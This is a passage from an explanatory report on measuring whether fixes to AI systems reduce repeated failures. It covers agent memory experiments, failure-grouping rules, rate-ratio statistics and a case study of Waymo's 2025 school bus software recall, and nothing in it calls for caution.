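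Philip and colleagues tested this on 398 tasks of seven kinds, including database questions, poker hands and banking conversations, given in mixed order. The table shows the average reward over five runs. The maximum is 1, and for six of the seven kinds of task, a reward of 0 means matching the published score of GPT-5.4, an earlier model, without memory.

| Model | No memory | One shared history | Separate histories | Separate groups with a choice of storage |
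|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Opus 5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

A single history shared across all 398 tasks was almost useless, although an earlier study had found that keeping the full history worked best when each kind of task ran separately. Separating the histories produced most of the improvement, and the choice of storage added less. Each separate history could hold 100,000 tokens, the same limit as the shared history, so some of the gain may have come from forgetting less.

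The full method cost 65% to 72% less than the shared history, mainly because the agent had less irrelevant text to process. It still cost 1.4 to 2 times as much as running the agent without memory.

The router sometimes separated related tasks and sometimes grouped tasks that should have been kept apart. In one run, Opus 4.7 divided the 97 banking conversations among 86 groups, so nearly every conversation began without any past experience. In three of its five runs, Gemini put the histories of three poker opponents in one group, although a strategy that beats one may lose to another. Philip and colleagues measured reward and cost, so their results don't show whether the agents repeated fewer failures. An agent may also read stored information that another agent has since updated, a problem they left for later work.

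### When to retire a lesson

A lesson's past success can protect it from deletion after it goes out of date. In REPAIR, a lesson qualifies for deletion only when it has at least four more harmful tags than helpful ones. If the refund lesson has 40 helpful tags and then becomes wrong, it needs 44 harmful tags to qualify. REPAIR can rewrite the lesson sooner, but the tag count alone reacts slowly, as DDM does after a long stable period. Counting only recent tags would make it react faster.

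After every 50 training tasks, one version of REPAIR deletes any lesson without a helpful or harmful tag. This reduces clutter, but it could remove a lesson about a rare failure before that failure recurs. REPAIR also stops editing its playbook once the agent is deployed, so a lesson that becomes wrong after release stays there until the operator reruns training.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, propose keeping more information with each lesson. For the refund agent, a record could look like this:

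| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The agent resent a refund without checking whether the first had gone through |
| Evidence | Payment logs from three double refunds |
| Scope | Refunds through this payment service |
| Owner | The payments team |
| Reason to review | Any change to how the service processes or reports refunds |
| Test | Simulate a timeout after a successful refund and check that the agent doesn't send another |

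A lesson's owner should narrow, replace or retire it when new evidence contradicts it. For example, Krentsel and colleagues describe a lesson that doubles the time an agent waits for a slow web service. The operator should retire that lesson once the service is fixed and never copy it to a system that needs fast responses.

They also want operators to enforce lessons through measures such as software checks or deployment rules. The payment software could refuse a second refund for the same dispute unless a person approves it. This rule would work even if the agent failed to retrieve the lesson, but it would still need review.

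Stored lessons take work to maintain. Krentsel and colleagues point to the expert systems of earlier decades, which stored specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. Those rules became inconsistent, interacted in unexpected ways and were expensive to maintain. Agents can write lessons faster than people can check them, so these problems could be worse. The proposal has not been tested in an experiment, and it is unknown whether such records would reduce repeated failures enough to justify the work of maintaining them.

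The tests could at least help an operator decide which lessons to keep. After changing the model or payment service, the operator can run the refund test several times each with and without the lesson. If the agent sends a second refund only when it follows the lesson, the operator should rewrite or retire the lesson. If the agent passes either way, the lesson may be unnecessary, but a handful of successful runs is weak evidence when the failure was already rare.

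## Measuring whether repeated failures have fallen

The number of failures often falls after a correction, but the correction may not be the reason. The team may have changed which failures it counts, the model may have received fewer risky cases, or the drop may be due to chance. To rule these out, the team needs a fixed rule for grouping failures, a count of the risky cases the model received, and a fair comparison.

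### Four rules for grouping failures

The simplest rule groups failures by outward behaviour, such as "the agent refunded a customer twice". It needs no diagnosis and matches what customers care about, but one behaviour can have several causes, as with the two Claude bugs. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) classifies symptoms and root causes separately. It links repeated reasoning steps and lost conversational context both to faults in how an agent tracks its own state and to faults in its connection to the language model.

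Grouping failures by root cause keeps those with different causes apart. In ordinary software, a root cause has a fairly clear definition. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), for example, counts everything that a single code patch corrects as one bug. A model's failures rarely come with such a patch, so the team has to rely on a diagnosis, which may be wrong. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tested 119 explanations of agent failures by checking whether the same failure appeared on related tasks. For 48 explanations (40%), the failure appeared on none of the related tasks, and only 20 explanations (17%) met the test's standard for a recurring behaviour. If a failure was never going to recur, its later count will be zero whether or not the team's correction works.

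A third rule uses an error signature, a label that software extracts from the logs. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that designs and tests changes to recommendation models. The system groups its failures by the recorded reason, the exception raised, any gateway error and the finding of an automatic checker. It extracts signatures by fixed rules, so the same kind of error gets the same label in every experiment.

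Signatures can still be misleading. Yang and colleagues note that a missing software library and a bug in the model's code both stop a training run, but the first needs a repaired environment and a retry, while the second needs new code. Some failures also produce no error. *Agent Mesh* (2026) reports an agent that made 54 calls in a loop. Every call succeeded, so none of the system's error-based guards detected the loop.

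The last rule groups failures whose descriptions are similar, as DeepEdu-F's similarity threshold did. *GPTrace* (2025) tested this idea on about 327,000 crashes of 14 programs, caused by 50 known bugs. It turns each crash report into an embedding and groups reports whose embeddings are close together. The older method, stack hashing, computes a short code from the list of functions running at the time of the crash and groups two crashes only if their codes match exactly. The table shows how many groups each tool made for three of the programs, and the averages over all 14.

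| | Actual bugs | Crashwalk (stack hashing) | GPTrace | DeFault | Igor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exif | 1 | 121 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| char2svg | 6 | 67 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| xmllint | 8 | 825 | 22 | 1 | 4 |
| Average purity | – | 98% | 98% | 82% | 78% |
| Average inverse purity | – | 69% | 94% | 97% | 83% |

Purity is the share of crashes that belong to the most common bug in their group, so it drops when a tool merges different bugs. Inverse purity is the share of crashes that fall in the group with the most crashes from their bug, so it drops when a tool splits one bug into many groups. Stack hashing rarely merged different bugs but split them badly. DeFault put all eight xmllint bugs into one group.

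Text similarity did best overall, but crash reports have a regular format that free-text diagnoses lack. Even with crash reports, the similarity search in *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) left the correct group out of the top ten results in 9 of 100 searches, compared with 17 for an older method.

### How a narrow rule flatters a fix

Suppose the fraud model misses 40 bursts of small purchases in a month, 30 of them on one shopping platform. The team retrains the model on examples from that platform, and the fraudsters move elsewhere. The number of attempted bursts stays the same.

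| Failure class | Missed before | Missed after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts on that platform | 30 | 3 | 90% |
| Bursts on any platform | 40 | 32 | 20% |

Both figures are correct, but a customer whose card was stolen will care about the second.

Error signatures can overstate the fall in repeated failures even more. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), some stack hashes include line numbers. If an engineer adds a few lines above the faulty one, the same bug gets a new hash. The old signature then disappears from the logs, so the bug appears fixed even if it is still there. The survey also describes a method that traced crashes to their cause and attributed millions of Internet Explorer crashes to one bug, while stack hashing spread them over many groups. A team that eliminated a few of those groups could have reported several successful fixes even though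 the bug remained.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* examined 32 papers on automatic bug-finding tools and found that many counted hashes or similar labels instead of bugs. It warned that the improvements those papers reported may be "modest or illusory".

A rule that counts too broad a range of failures as repeats can hide a real improvement. If a correction eliminates a cause behind 10 of 100 failures, the total falls by 10%, which is well within the normal variation from month to month. It helps to define both a narrow class of failure and a broad one before releasing the correction, then report results for both. It also helps if the people who classify later failures don't know which version of the model produced them, because people who hope the correction worked may classify a borderline case as a different problem.

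### The failure rate and the rate ratio

The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of exposures:

r = x / n

A failure rate is more useful when its exposure is closer to the failure. Missed bursts per payment falls when thieves attempt fewer bursts, even if the model catches the same share of them, so missed bursts per attempted burst is a better measure of the model's ability. That rate is harder to obtain because the team has to count the bursts the model caught as well as those it missed.

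To compare two periods, the team divides the new rate by the old one:

R = (x₁ / n₁) / (x₀ / n₀)

A rate ratio of 1 means no change and 0.5 means that failures became half as common. When failures are rare and independent, an approximate 95% interval runs from R/k to R × k, where

k = exp(1.96 × √(1/x₀ + 1/x₁))

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars brakes too late for pedestrians 12 times in 40,000 encounters before a correction and 4 times in another 40,000 after it. R is 0.33 and k is 3.1, so the interval runs from 0.11 to 1.03. The data are compatible with a reduction of almost 90% and, just barely, with no reduction. With three times as many encounters and failures in each period, the interval would run from 0.17 to 0.64.

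k depends only on the number of failures, not on the exposures, so a company can report millions of miles or payments and still know little about how the rate of a rare failure has changed.

### When there are no failures after the fix

Companies often announce that a failure has not happened since the correction. The formula above doesn't work in this case, because 1/x₁ is infinite when x₁ is zero. Instead, if a model would have m failures on average over some period, and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m).

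Suppose the cars never brake late in the first 5,000 encounters after the correction. The old rate was 12 failures in 40,000 encounters, so an unchanged model would average 1.5 failures in 5,000. The chance that it has no failures is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. A correction that only halved the rate would result in no failures 47% of the time.

By the same reasoning, the 95% upper bound on the new rate after n encounters without a failure is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 5%.

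| Encounters without a failure | 95% upper bound on the new rate | Compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 per 10,000 | twice as high |
| 10,000 | 3 per 10,000 | the same |
| 20,000 | 1.5 per 10,000 | half |
| 100,000 | 0.3 per 10,000 | a tenth |

The team needs about 10,000 encounters without a failure before the upper bound on the failure rate falls to the rate before the correction, and about 100,000 to support a claim that the correction removed 90% of the failures.

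These figures treat the old rate as known, but it was estimated from only 12 failures and has a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 5.2 per 10,000. To allow for this, the team can calculate how the 12 failures would have been distributed between the two periods if the failure rate had not changed. Each failure would have had a 40-in-45 chance of falling in the earlier period, so the chance of all 12 falling there would have been 24%. The team needs about 11,300 clean encounters to bring that probability below 5%.

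Clustered failures weaken the evidence much more. If the 12 cases of late braking happened on three evenings of low sun, four each time, the record contains only three independent events. An unchanged fleet would then complete 5,000 encounters without a failure about 69% of the time. A fraud team faces the same problem if it counts individual purchases instead of bursts.

When a team stops counting also affects the result. If it waits for a quiet spell and then announces success, the clean record is partly due to when it stopped. The team should decide before release how many exposures it will observe.

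### Fix effectiveness

Engineers who test military equipment have measured corrections in this way for decades. *MIL-HDBK-189C*, a US military handbook on reliability growth, defines a fix effectiveness factor, d, as the fraction by which a correction reduces the rate of one kind of failure:

d = 1 − R

For the cars with 12 failures before and 4 after, d is 67%, with an interval from −3% to 89%. A negative value would mean the failure had become more common.

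The handbook uses d to predict how a system will perform after several corrections. If a kind of failure occurred N times in a test, it should occur (1 − d) × N times when the test is repeated. In a simulated example, a system fails 42 times in 400 hours. Ten of these failures have causes that the developers don't intend to correct. The other 32 come from 16 causes, with assumed values of d from 46% to 92%. Multiplying each count by its (1 − d) leaves about 8 of the 32, so the expected total falls from 42 to 18, and the average time between failures rises from 9.5 hours to 22.4.

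That prediction is too optimistic because it includes only the causes that appeared during the test. Adding the handbook model's estimate for causes that hadn't yet appeared lowers the predicted average time between failures to 14.8 hours. A team that has corrected every failure it knows about should likewise expect new ones. The handbook's models also assume that corrections create no new kinds of failure. Retraining often does create them, as negative flips show, so a team should report new failures alongside the effectiveness of the fix.

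The larger weakness is that d is usually a guess. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) notes that the values come from experts or historical data, which limits the credibility of any claim based on them. *Discrete Reliability Projection* (Snyder, Fregeau and Spalding, 2014) gives the example of a missile programme with 27 trials and 11 failures, a success rate of 59%. With assumed values of d between 70% and 95%, the projected success rate after the corrections is 82%. This projection is a reasonable way to plan the next test, but it can't show that the corrections worked, because it assumes that they did.

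In another of their examples, a team corrects a fault in the middle of a test, with 11 trials before the correction and 13 after. Snyder and colleagues explain that the team can't simply pool the 24 trials, because the earlier and later trials tested different systems. They treat the correction as 100% effective and adjust the earlier results to match. This narrows the 80% confidence interval for the success rate to 65–90%, compared with 56–91% using the later trials alone. Most of the added precision depends on the assumption that the correction worked perfectly, which is easy to mistake for evidence.

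### When drift imitates a fix

A failure rate can fall sharply while the model stays the same. Suppose driverless cars fail on 2% of trips in rain and 0.1% of trips in dry weather. In a wet month, 30% of trips are in rain, so the overall failure rate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.67%. In a drier month, only 10% of trips are in rain, so the rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%. Someone who compared only the overall rates could wrongly credit a software update released between the two months with a 57% reduction in failures.

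To separate changed conditions from changed behaviour, the team splits the exposures by condition. Let w be the share of trips in each condition and r the failure rate in it, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one. Then

change in overall rate = Σ (w₁ − w₀) × r₀ + Σ w₁ × (r₁ − r₀)

where both sums run over the conditions. The first sum is the effect of changed conditions, and the second is the effect of changed behaviour. In the example, the first is −0.38 percentage points, which is the whole fall, and the second is zero.

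Economists use a similar split, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to study disparities between groups, as *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out.

The split is less clear-cut when both the weather and the failure rates change. Suppose the update also halves the failure rate in rain, to 1%. The overall rate falls from 0.67% to 0.19%, a drop of 0.48 points. The formula attributes 0.38 points to the weather and 0.10 to the update. But it uses the drier month's shares to measure the update's effect, and that month had little rain for the update to help with. Using the wetter month's shares is also valid, and attributes 0.30 points to the update and 0.18 to the weather. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) similarly notes that changed inputs and a changed relation between inputs and outputs can compound each other.

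A team should therefore state which conditions its claim refers to. With the wetter month's weather, the update would have cut the overall rate from 0.67% to 0.37%, a fix effectiveness of 45%. In the drier month, it cut the rate from 0.29% to 0.19%, or 34%. The separate figures for each condition, 50% in rain and 0% in dry weather, are the most informative.

This comparison works only for conditions that occurred in both periods. If snow fell only after the update, nobody knows how the old version would have handled it. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares the two failure rates on a shared distribution, which contains only the kinds of case found in both periods. It attributes the rest of the change in failure rate to the inputs.

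Conditions that nobody recorded can still distort the formula's result. If the rainy trips before the update were mostly in downpours and the later ones in drizzle, the estimated effect of the update will include the effect of lighter rain. Drift can also hide an improvement. The National Research Council describes a system whose developers find and correct faults during a test at low temperatures, then test it again at high temperatures. The system may fail more often in the second test even though it has fewer faults.

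A team that controls the test can prevent the problem by keeping the mix of conditions constant. *MIL-HDBK-189C* recommends "balanced" test intervals. For a tank, each would include the planned number of cannon rounds per hour and the planned proportions of main roads, minor roads and open country.

### Regression to the mean

Teams usually correct a failure when it has just become unusually frequent. Part of such a peak is often chance, so the count tends to fall afterwards whatever the team does. Suppose a fraud team tracks 100 failure classes, each of which averages five failures a month. In any month, the ten worst classes will have about nine failures each by chance. If the team makes corrections to those ten that have no effect, they will still average about five failures the next month, a fall of about 45%.

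The same thing happens with single cases when a model's behaviour varies from run to run, so Kansal and colleagues compared their method with plain retries.

To avoid mistaking luck for improvement, the team should take the old failure rate from a longer period before the bad month that prompted the correction. If the correction takes several weeks to prepare, the failures during those weeks also make a good baseline, because the team has already chosen which class of failure to correct.

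### Changed reporting

Many failure counts depend on people reporting failures, and a fix can change how often they do so. Customers who hear that a company has solved a problem may stop looking for it, or they may already have given up on reporting it. Suppose 200 failures occur each month, both before and after the company announces a fix. If customers report half of them before the announcement but only 30% afterward, the company will record 60 failures instead of 100 and conclude that failures fell by 40%. Publicity can also lead customers to report more failures, which can make a successful fix appear to have made the problem worse.

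One check is to track a second kind of failure that is reported through the same channel but that the correction shouldn't affect. If reports of that failure also fall by 40%, people are probably just reporting less. The random audit described earlier is a better check because it doesn't depend on reports.

### Several fixes in one release

A release often contains several changes, and a fall in failures afterwards doesn't show which change caused it. Yang and colleagues point out that, in their own experiments, an improvement from adding change B to a model that already has change A supports using the two together but doesn't measure what B would do alone.

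When two changes prevent some of the same failures, it is harder to tell how much each one helps. Suppose the fraud model misses 100 bursts a month. Either retraining the model or adding a rule that holds a card after its fourth quick purchase would reduce this to 50, and doing both would reduce it to 40. If the team does both and later removes the rule, the count rises by only 10. The rule then looks almost useless, even though it would prevent 50 misses without retraining. To measure the separate and combined effects, the team would have to randomly assign cardholders to get neither change, only the rule, only the new model, or both.

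Teams without enough traffic for four groups can release the changes a few weeks apart, but this leaves some known failures uncorrected for longer.

### Before-and-after counts

The simplest study compares the failure rate before a release with the rate after it. These comparisons are easy to make, and they are often all that outsiders have, as with Waymo's failures around school buses. But every problem described above can affect them, because the weather, customers, fraudsters and other software may have changed between the two periods.

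A comparison series helps separate a correction's effect from other changes. Suppose missed bursts fall by 50% after a correction, while a similar kind of fraud that the correction doesn't address falls by 20%. If missed bursts would also have fallen by 20% without the correction, its own rate ratio is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, so it removed about 37% of the failures that would otherwise have occurred. That assumption is hard to verify, but the two series should at least have moved together in the months before the release.

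### Staggered and randomised rollouts

In a staggered rollout, different groups get the new version at different times. At each stage, the team compares the groups that have it with those that don't yet. Suppose a company updates its cars in five cities, one every two weeks, in random order. When two cities have the update, their failure rate has fallen from 4 to 2 per 10,000 encounters, a ratio of 0.5. In the other three, it has fallen from 4 to 3, a ratio of 0.75, perhaps because the weather improved everywhere. The update's rate ratio is 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, so it removed about a third of the failures. A before-and-after count in the two updated cities alone would have given a reduction of half.

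With only five cities, one local storm can distort the result. If managers update the worst city first, regression to the mean will make the update look better than it is.

A randomised rollout gives the new version to randomly chosen users, cars or cards and runs the old version on the rest at the same time. On average, both groups face the same conditions, including those that nobody recorded. The fraud team should assign whole cards, because assigning single payments would split a burst of payments between the two versions.

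Even with random assignment, the team needs many encounters to detect a drop in a rare failure. If the failure rate without the correction is 3 per 10,000 encounters, the team needs about 160,000 encounters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that the correction halves it. For rarer failures, even the largest practical trial may be too small.

The groups can also affect each other. Fraudsters who find that their method fails on some cards may concentrate on the others, which raises the failure rate under the old model and exaggerates the benefit of the new one. When a failure can injure someone, it is hard to justify leaving it uncorrected in half the fleet just to measure the effect. But if the company can't update every car at once, choosing the order at random has almost no downside.

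### Replaying the same cases

A team can also run the same recorded cases through the old and new versions. Because the cases are identical, a change in weather or customers cannot explain a difference in the results. When an agent proposes a change to AgentX's own error-classification software, the system replays the same archived inputs before and after the change, including failures the change is meant to correct and successful cases it should not affect.

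To test a change to an agent's instructions, the system generates new plans with both the old and new instructions, because rechecking an old plan can't show whether the new instructions would lead to a better one. Yang and colleagues report that after one such revision, the number of first drafts that passed the structural checks rose from 15 of 40 (37.5%) to 38 of 40 (95%). The number of plans that left out a required part with no note of the omission fell from four to zero.

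Because both sets of plans were new, regression to the mean can't explain the improvement. But earlier failures on these same 40 tasks had informed the revision, so the result shows that the revision repaired known faults but is weaker evidence about new tasks. Yang and colleagues describe a stricter automated procedure, which withholds some target cases and controls from the agent that writes the correction. After release, the system also monitors for the same error signature and can reopen the investigation if it returns.

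Failure rates measured from a small number of replayed trials are imprecise. *ProbeAgent* replayed 18 matched trials with each of several language models and found failure rates from 22.2% for Kimi K3 to 94.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. The lower rate represents 4 failures in 18 trials, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 45%. The test set also contained only failures chosen because they distinguished well between the models, so neither rate estimates how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

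Like a shadow deployment, a replay can't show how the world responds to the new version. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the pedestrian still moves exactly as recorded. A simulator can let the pedestrian react, but the result depends on how accurately it models pedestrians.

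## Waymo's school bus fix and the outside evidence

In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, updated its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, called a stop arm, while children get on or off, and every state requires drivers to wait. The case is unusually well documented because one school district had cameras on all its buses, so outsiders can check Waymo's claims against an independent count.

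### How a release introduced the fault

Waymo gives its own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

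The feature was older than the release, but Waymo says the fault appeared only with the new prediction method, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. If so, the update broke something the cars had done correctly before, much like a negative flip.

Waymo's on-road monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. In October, engineers investigating a rise in the rate of such events identified the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on 3,067 vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. It finished eight weeks after the first known case.

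After the correction, a car should no longer prioritize getting out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. The same release included other improvements to how cars behave around buses. Waymo describes the release as a software update and doesn't mention training a model on the failures. The case can therefore show whether a software fix lasted, but it isn't evidence for or against continual learning.

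Outsiders can't easily check whether the August release was the only cause of the rise, because it came out one day after Austin's school year began. Few school buses run in summer, so the number of cars passing buses would probably have risen in late August with any software. Waymo says the rate also rose, but gives no figures.

The fault also probably doesn't explain every case. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), Atlanta's public schools reported six cases since May, three months before the August release. The latest was on 11 November.

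### Counts from Austin's bus cameras

NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October. According to its *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency acted on a media report from Atlanta, where a Waymo car had stopped beside a school bus and then driven around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign weren't visible. Before the November update, the company also said it had already made improvements, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*.

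The Atlanta case led the Austin school district to check its own footage. An official says in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo car. The district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Its count of illegal passes therefore doesn't depend on complaints, and publicity about the fix is unlikely to have changed it much.

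Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras recorded 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, Austin ISD (2025), the school district, put the average at 1.5 a week. It also complained that five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place.

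Some or all of the cars involved in those five violations may still have had the old software, so the violations don't show that the new version failed. Waymo began installing the update on 5 November and finished on 17 November, and all five violations happened by 14 November. The district couldn't have known this and reasonably took the letter to mean that the problem was solved. An operator can avoid this confusion by telling customers the date on which the last vehicle will receive an update.

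The next violation is harder to dismiss. On 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, the district issued its 20th citation, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). A district official says in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car passed it.

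By mid-January the district's total was 24 violations. Particle's *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*, a news aggregator's summary, dates the other four to 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 January. A 25th, on 14 January, appears in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an early account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The total was still 25 in early March, when a district police official spoke to The Texas Tribune.

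The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Waymo refused, so its cars continued to encounter school buses throughout this period.

### Why Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault

In its recall report, Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so Waymo's count left out at least seven. Waymo doesn't discuss the others, but much of the gap is probably due to different counting criteria. Austin counted every Waymo car that illegally passed a bus for any reason, while Waymo counted only those that had stopped or were stopping and then set off because the software determined that they were in the way.

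The Austin school district's count of violations starts on 19 August, about four weeks before most of the fleet received the faulty release, so some of the violations may have happened too early for the release to have caused them.

A local television station reviewed video of Waymo cars passing school buses, and NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes what it found. Some cars stopped and then drove around the bus a few seconds later, which fits the fault in the recall report. Others drove past the first stop arm, halted abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second. These cars may have recognised the bus too late, and changing their priorities wouldn't correct that.

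Waymo filed its report nine days after the violation of 1 December, yet listed no related citation after 14 November. Waymo counts failures by cause, which gives it a clean record after the fix, but the failure recurred within two weeks if counted by behaviour, as Austin does. NHTSA (2025) defined the failure even more broadly in the questions it sent Waymo on 3 December. It included passing a bus that was only preparing to load or unload passengers, or was just finishing.

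### The violation rate before and after the fix

Austin's figures allow a rough comparison of violations per school day. The calculation below counts all weekdays except those in Thanksgiving week, two weeks at Christmas and one week in spring, when the schools were probably closed. It does not exclude single-day holidays.

From 19 August to 17 November, when the rollout ended, there were 19 violations in 65 days, or 0.29 a day. From 18 November to 16 January, there were six in 29 days, or 0.21 a day. The rate ratio is 0.71, and the interval method from the previous section gives a range of 0.28 to 1.77. On this evidence, the change in the daily rate could have been anywhere from a 72% fall to a 77% rise.

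The result depends on how long the count continues and how the comparison treats the rollout, when some cars had the old software and some the new. The five violations after Waymo's letter came within seven weekdays, compared with about one every four weekdays before that. Leaving out the rollout removes those five and lowers the earlier rate to 14 violations in 57 days.

| End of the later period | Violations | School days | Rate ratio, rollout included | Rate ratio, rollout left out |
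|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | 6 | 29 | 0.71 (0.28–1.77) | 0.84 (0.32–2.19) |
| 27 February | 6 | 59 | 0.35 (0.14–0.87) | 0.41 (0.16–1.08) |
| 22 May, on Waymo's word | 7 | 114 | 0.21 (0.09–0.50) | 0.25 (0.10–0.62) |

The last row adds a violation on 25 March, reported in Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The row is based on the assumption that this was the only violation that month and on Waymo's later statement that it has received no citations since March.

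Violations in Austin therefore probably became less frequent, but the evidence was weak in January, when the district and Waymo were arguing about whether the fix had worked. By the end of February, the estimated fall was about 60% to 65%, though the interval still barely includes no change if the rollout is excluded. These intervals also understate the uncertainty, because two of the six violations happened on consecutive days in December and may have had a common cause.

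Waymo kept working on the problem over the winter, so later changes, rather than the November update, could explain some or all of the lower rate in spring.

### What the missing exposure data leave unknown

A school day is a poor measure of exposure, since it doesn't show how many stopped buses the cars met. To get from violations per day to violations per encounter, the rate ratio has to be divided by the change in encounters:

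ratio per encounter = ratio per day / (encounters per day after / encounters per day before)

If the number of encounters per day doubled after the fix, the ratio of 0.35 for the period to the end of February would become about 0.17 per encounter, and the cars improved much more than the daily count suggests. If encounters fell to about a third of their earlier level, the ratio per encounter would be about 1, and the cars were as likely as before to pass each bus they met. An increase in encounters seems more likely than a decrease because Waymo was expanding. By the time of the March violation, it served 140 square miles of Austin.

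The only public figure for encounters comes from Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. He gave no figure for Austin and did not say how many of those buses had their signals on. The 19 violations in 13 weeks would be a failure rate of about 0.3% if the Austin cars met 500 stopped buses a week in autumn, or about 0.07% if they met 2,000.

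NHTSA's December questions to Waymo included how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The deadline for a reply was 20 January 2026, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), but no answer appears to be public.

The same gap makes Waymo's strongest claim impossible to check. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), Peña says he believes the updates improved performance around school buses to a level "better than human drivers". Waymo's safety board reviewed how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company published neither that rate nor the rate for its own vehicles.

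Austin's citations offer a partial check on the period before the fix. When Waymo had 19 violations, the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations to all drivers since August, so Waymo's share was just under 0.3%. Its violation rate per encounter with a stopped bus would be less than a third of the average driver's if its cars accounted for 1% of all such encounters, but almost three times the average if they accounted for 0.1%. Either share is possible. A comparison for the months after the fix would also need the number of citations other drivers received in those months.

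The district's police official made a different comparison, telling The Texas Tribune that people tend not to reoffend once they get a ticket, while Waymo's cars did. That is a fair complaint about how slowly the company corrected the problem, but it is little help in judging the risk at each bus, because one driver may encounter a few stopped buses a month while the same Waymo software encounters them all over the city every school day.

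Waymo often answers questions about school buses by citing its crash record. NPR notes that independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. But none of the violations that Waymo linked to the fault led to a collision, so its crash record could stay excellent while the cars kept passing buses.

### The parking-lot test and the remote worker

In early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for further tests. Waymo brought two cars to the four-hour session, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations occurred afterwards.

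The session was apparently meant to help the cars recognise bus signals, according to The Texas Tribune. Waymo could have used the data to train a model, but it has not said publicly whether it did. The session also can't show that the problem was solved. Even if the cars had behaved perfectly at 300 staged stops, their true failure rate could still have been as high as 1%. A parking lot also lacks the traffic, side streets and multiple lanes that the cars face on school bus routes.

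Better school bus recognition might not have prevented one of the later violations. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a Waymo car without passengers approached a school bus from the opposite direction on East Oltorf Street while the bus was loading children. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistance worker, one of the people who advise the cars when the software is unsure: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

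Five other vehicles passed that bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The NTSB calls its account preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause. If the account is right, the car first responded correctly, and a person's mistake overrode that response.

Austin counts this violation as the same failure as the earlier ones, but it had a different cause and would need a different remedy. Waymo could train its remote workers better or show them clearer video. It could also stop the cars from acting on a "No" when their own cameras show an extended stop arm. NHTSA had already asked in December how remote workers decide whether a car may pass a bus. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the other violations after the fix involved a remote worker.

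### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. NHTSA uses a recall query to gather information, which can lead to a new or wider recall, but it has not found that the fix failed.

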